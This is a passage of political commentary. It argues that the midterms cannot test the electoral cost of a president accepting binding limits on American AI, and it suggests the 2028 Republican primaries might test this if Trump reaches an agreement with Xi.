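The midterms therefore can't show what would happen to a president who accepted binding limits on American AI. Testing that would require a politician to sign or promise such an agreement, and an opponent to spend months telling voters it was a mistake. This could first happen in the 2028 Republican presidential primaries, if Trump reaches such an agreement with Xi before then. His would-be successors would have to decide whether to defend the agreement, as Bush did in 1988, or run against it, as Reagan did in 1976.
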